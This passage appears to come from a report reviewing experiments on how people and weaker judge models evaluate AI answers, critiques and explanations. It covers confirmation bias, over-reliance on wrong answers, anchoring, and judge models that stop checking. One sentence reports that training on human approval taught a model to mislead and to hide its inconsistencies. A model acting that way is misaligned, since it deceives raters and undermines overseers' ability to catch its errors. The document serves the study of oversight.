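Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. In both experiments the model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They gave probabilities before and after the model's help, so the results allow both comparisons described above.

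In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking with GPT-3.5, and their only help came from language models. The extended paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the full results. On average, participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. A person who started with 50% confidence in the model's answer would have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but wrong answers still persuaded them.

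Participants' final accuracy was 71%, so they would have done better by accepting all the model's answers. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Participants must therefore have sided with the model in about 82% of the cases where it was right and 62% of those where it was wrong, an acceptance gap of about 20 points.

Even this may overstate how well participants catch errors. The model had given its answers before the experiment, and in 20 of the 72 successes its replies supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants worked out the answer themselves, by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing together its replies.

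Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards its preferred answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate when that answer was wrong. But they were not significantly more accurate overall, and their probabilities were less accurate than the other group's. The exploratory result fits the debate experiments, where hearing the other side helped most when the first model was wrong.

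The second experiment gave people more time and let them check GPT-4's answers. The 106 participants, all freelancers, answered 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability for each question before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received questions from GPT-4 that might help them evaluate its answer.

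After roughly 16 hours of research per person, accuracy was 74% without the lists and 73% with them. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have given 75%. On average, research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though the increase was smaller than for its right answers.

Many participants took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One who became more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". As with the critique of the hospital ship summary, finding nothing is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. These searches were often poorly aimed. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

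Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, since participants began their research believing the model was usually right, much as some participants in the COVID-19 debates arrived with firm views. But everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the answer from the effect of misleading material online. Some questions may have been hard for both GPT-4 and the participants because the most obvious evidence favoured the wrong answer.

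### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Research on explanations is also relevant, because a critique is a short explanation of why something is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for 80 online workers to check factual claims. People who read a model's explanation of whether a claim was true were on average about as accurate as people who used a search engine, and much faster. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong, so here too the average hid a difference that depended on whether the model was right.

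Si and colleagues then had the model explain both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did not do significantly better than with a search engine. They concluded that explanations "may not be a reliable replacement for reading the retrieved passages", especially when a wrong explanation could do serious harm. A current model would give wrong explanations less often than the early model they used, but people might not be any better at recognising the wrong ones, and better-written explanations might make it harder.

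*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which a model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent.

Both findings support the view that the outcome depends on having something to check. Sources let readers look beyond the model's account, and inconsistencies are visible in the text. But inconsistencies may disappear with training. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on models that learned to mislead, training on human approval taught the model to stop contradicting itself.

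### When judge models stop checking

When the judge is a model, researchers can look for signs of checking in its written reasons. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with it. The weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers examined samples of correct verdicts for evidence that the judge had worked through the problem itself.

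The table compares judges who saw only the proposer's side with judges who also heard a critic. Scores are F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions. Each range for checking includes versions with and without follow-up arguments.

| Stronger model and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
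| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, grids | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, grids | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | +1.4, not significant | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2, not significant | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the last two, the critic was about as good as the judge. Those judges had often checked solutions when working alone, but with a critic they mostly summarised its opinion as testimony.

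The fall in checking barely affected the scores of the last two judges. A judge that stops checking and follows a critic of about the same ability stays about as accurate. A developer who tracked only the scores would not notice that the judge had stopped contributing, and the lack of checking would do damage if the critic later got worse.

Good scores don't prove that a judge is checking the critique, either. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, but a judge that copied a good critic would also match it. Evidence of checking therefore has to come from the written verdicts. This evidence is imperfect because a model can write out a derivation that did not determine its verdict, but a judge that writes no derivation gives little sign of checking.

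Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions they identified, a better critic and a judge that verifies, were always present or absent together, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The two judges that stopped checking could still see the problem and the proposed solution.

### Four ratings of one paper

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, report a small trial that looks like anchoring. They chose a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected after reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT-5.1 wrote a critique of the paper without a rating. Four new people read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

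These ratings are much closer together than the original ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the detailed critique may have anchored all four raters near the borderline. The raters can't have copied the critic's rating, because the critique didn't contain one. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8. If the critique influenced the raters, it probably did so through the strengths and weaknesses it listed.

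But the trial proves very little, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It involved one paper, and the four raters were different people from the original reviewers. Four people who had never seen the critique might also have given similar ratings by chance. A proper test would randomly assign many reviewers to rate several papers with or without a critique, and compare how much the ratings vary in each group.

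Only two of the four raters opened the paper. Both rated it 5, and the two who relied on the critique alone gave it a 5 and a 6. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing.

### Raters with no source at all

None of these studies asked people to judge critiques of a document they could not see. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues comes closest, because participants could consult only the model, but it answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, and there was no hidden document. The people who read only explanations in the study by Si and colleagues were in a similar position. The two peer reviewers who never opened the paper did judge a document from a critique alone, but they chose to, and two people are far too few to learn from.

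The studies suggest that a rater with no source will often follow a confident critic who is wrong. People did so even when the evidence against the model was on the screen or when they had 20 minutes to search the web, and a rater without the source has fewer chances to notice a mistake. Such raters do sometimes notice, however. In the debate experiments, human judges who could not read the story kept an acceptance gap of about 48 points with a single human consultant, though they could ask questions and had verified quotes.

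The usual precaution against anchoring, asking raters for a judgement before showing them the critique, is harder to apply when they haven't read the source. A rater who has read only the summary of Yafa's story can say how plausible it sounds, or how often such summaries are wrong, but has no independent opinion about which parent the soldiers took.

The rater could form a judgment from an excerpt. Shi and colleagues cite a DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. A critic's software could likewise begin by showing the rater the verified passage about the winter of 1990, with the paragraphs around it, and asking whom the soldiers took. It would reveal the critic's objection only after the rater had answered. The rater would therefore have read the passage without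 knowing what it was cited to prove, although the critic would still have chosen it.
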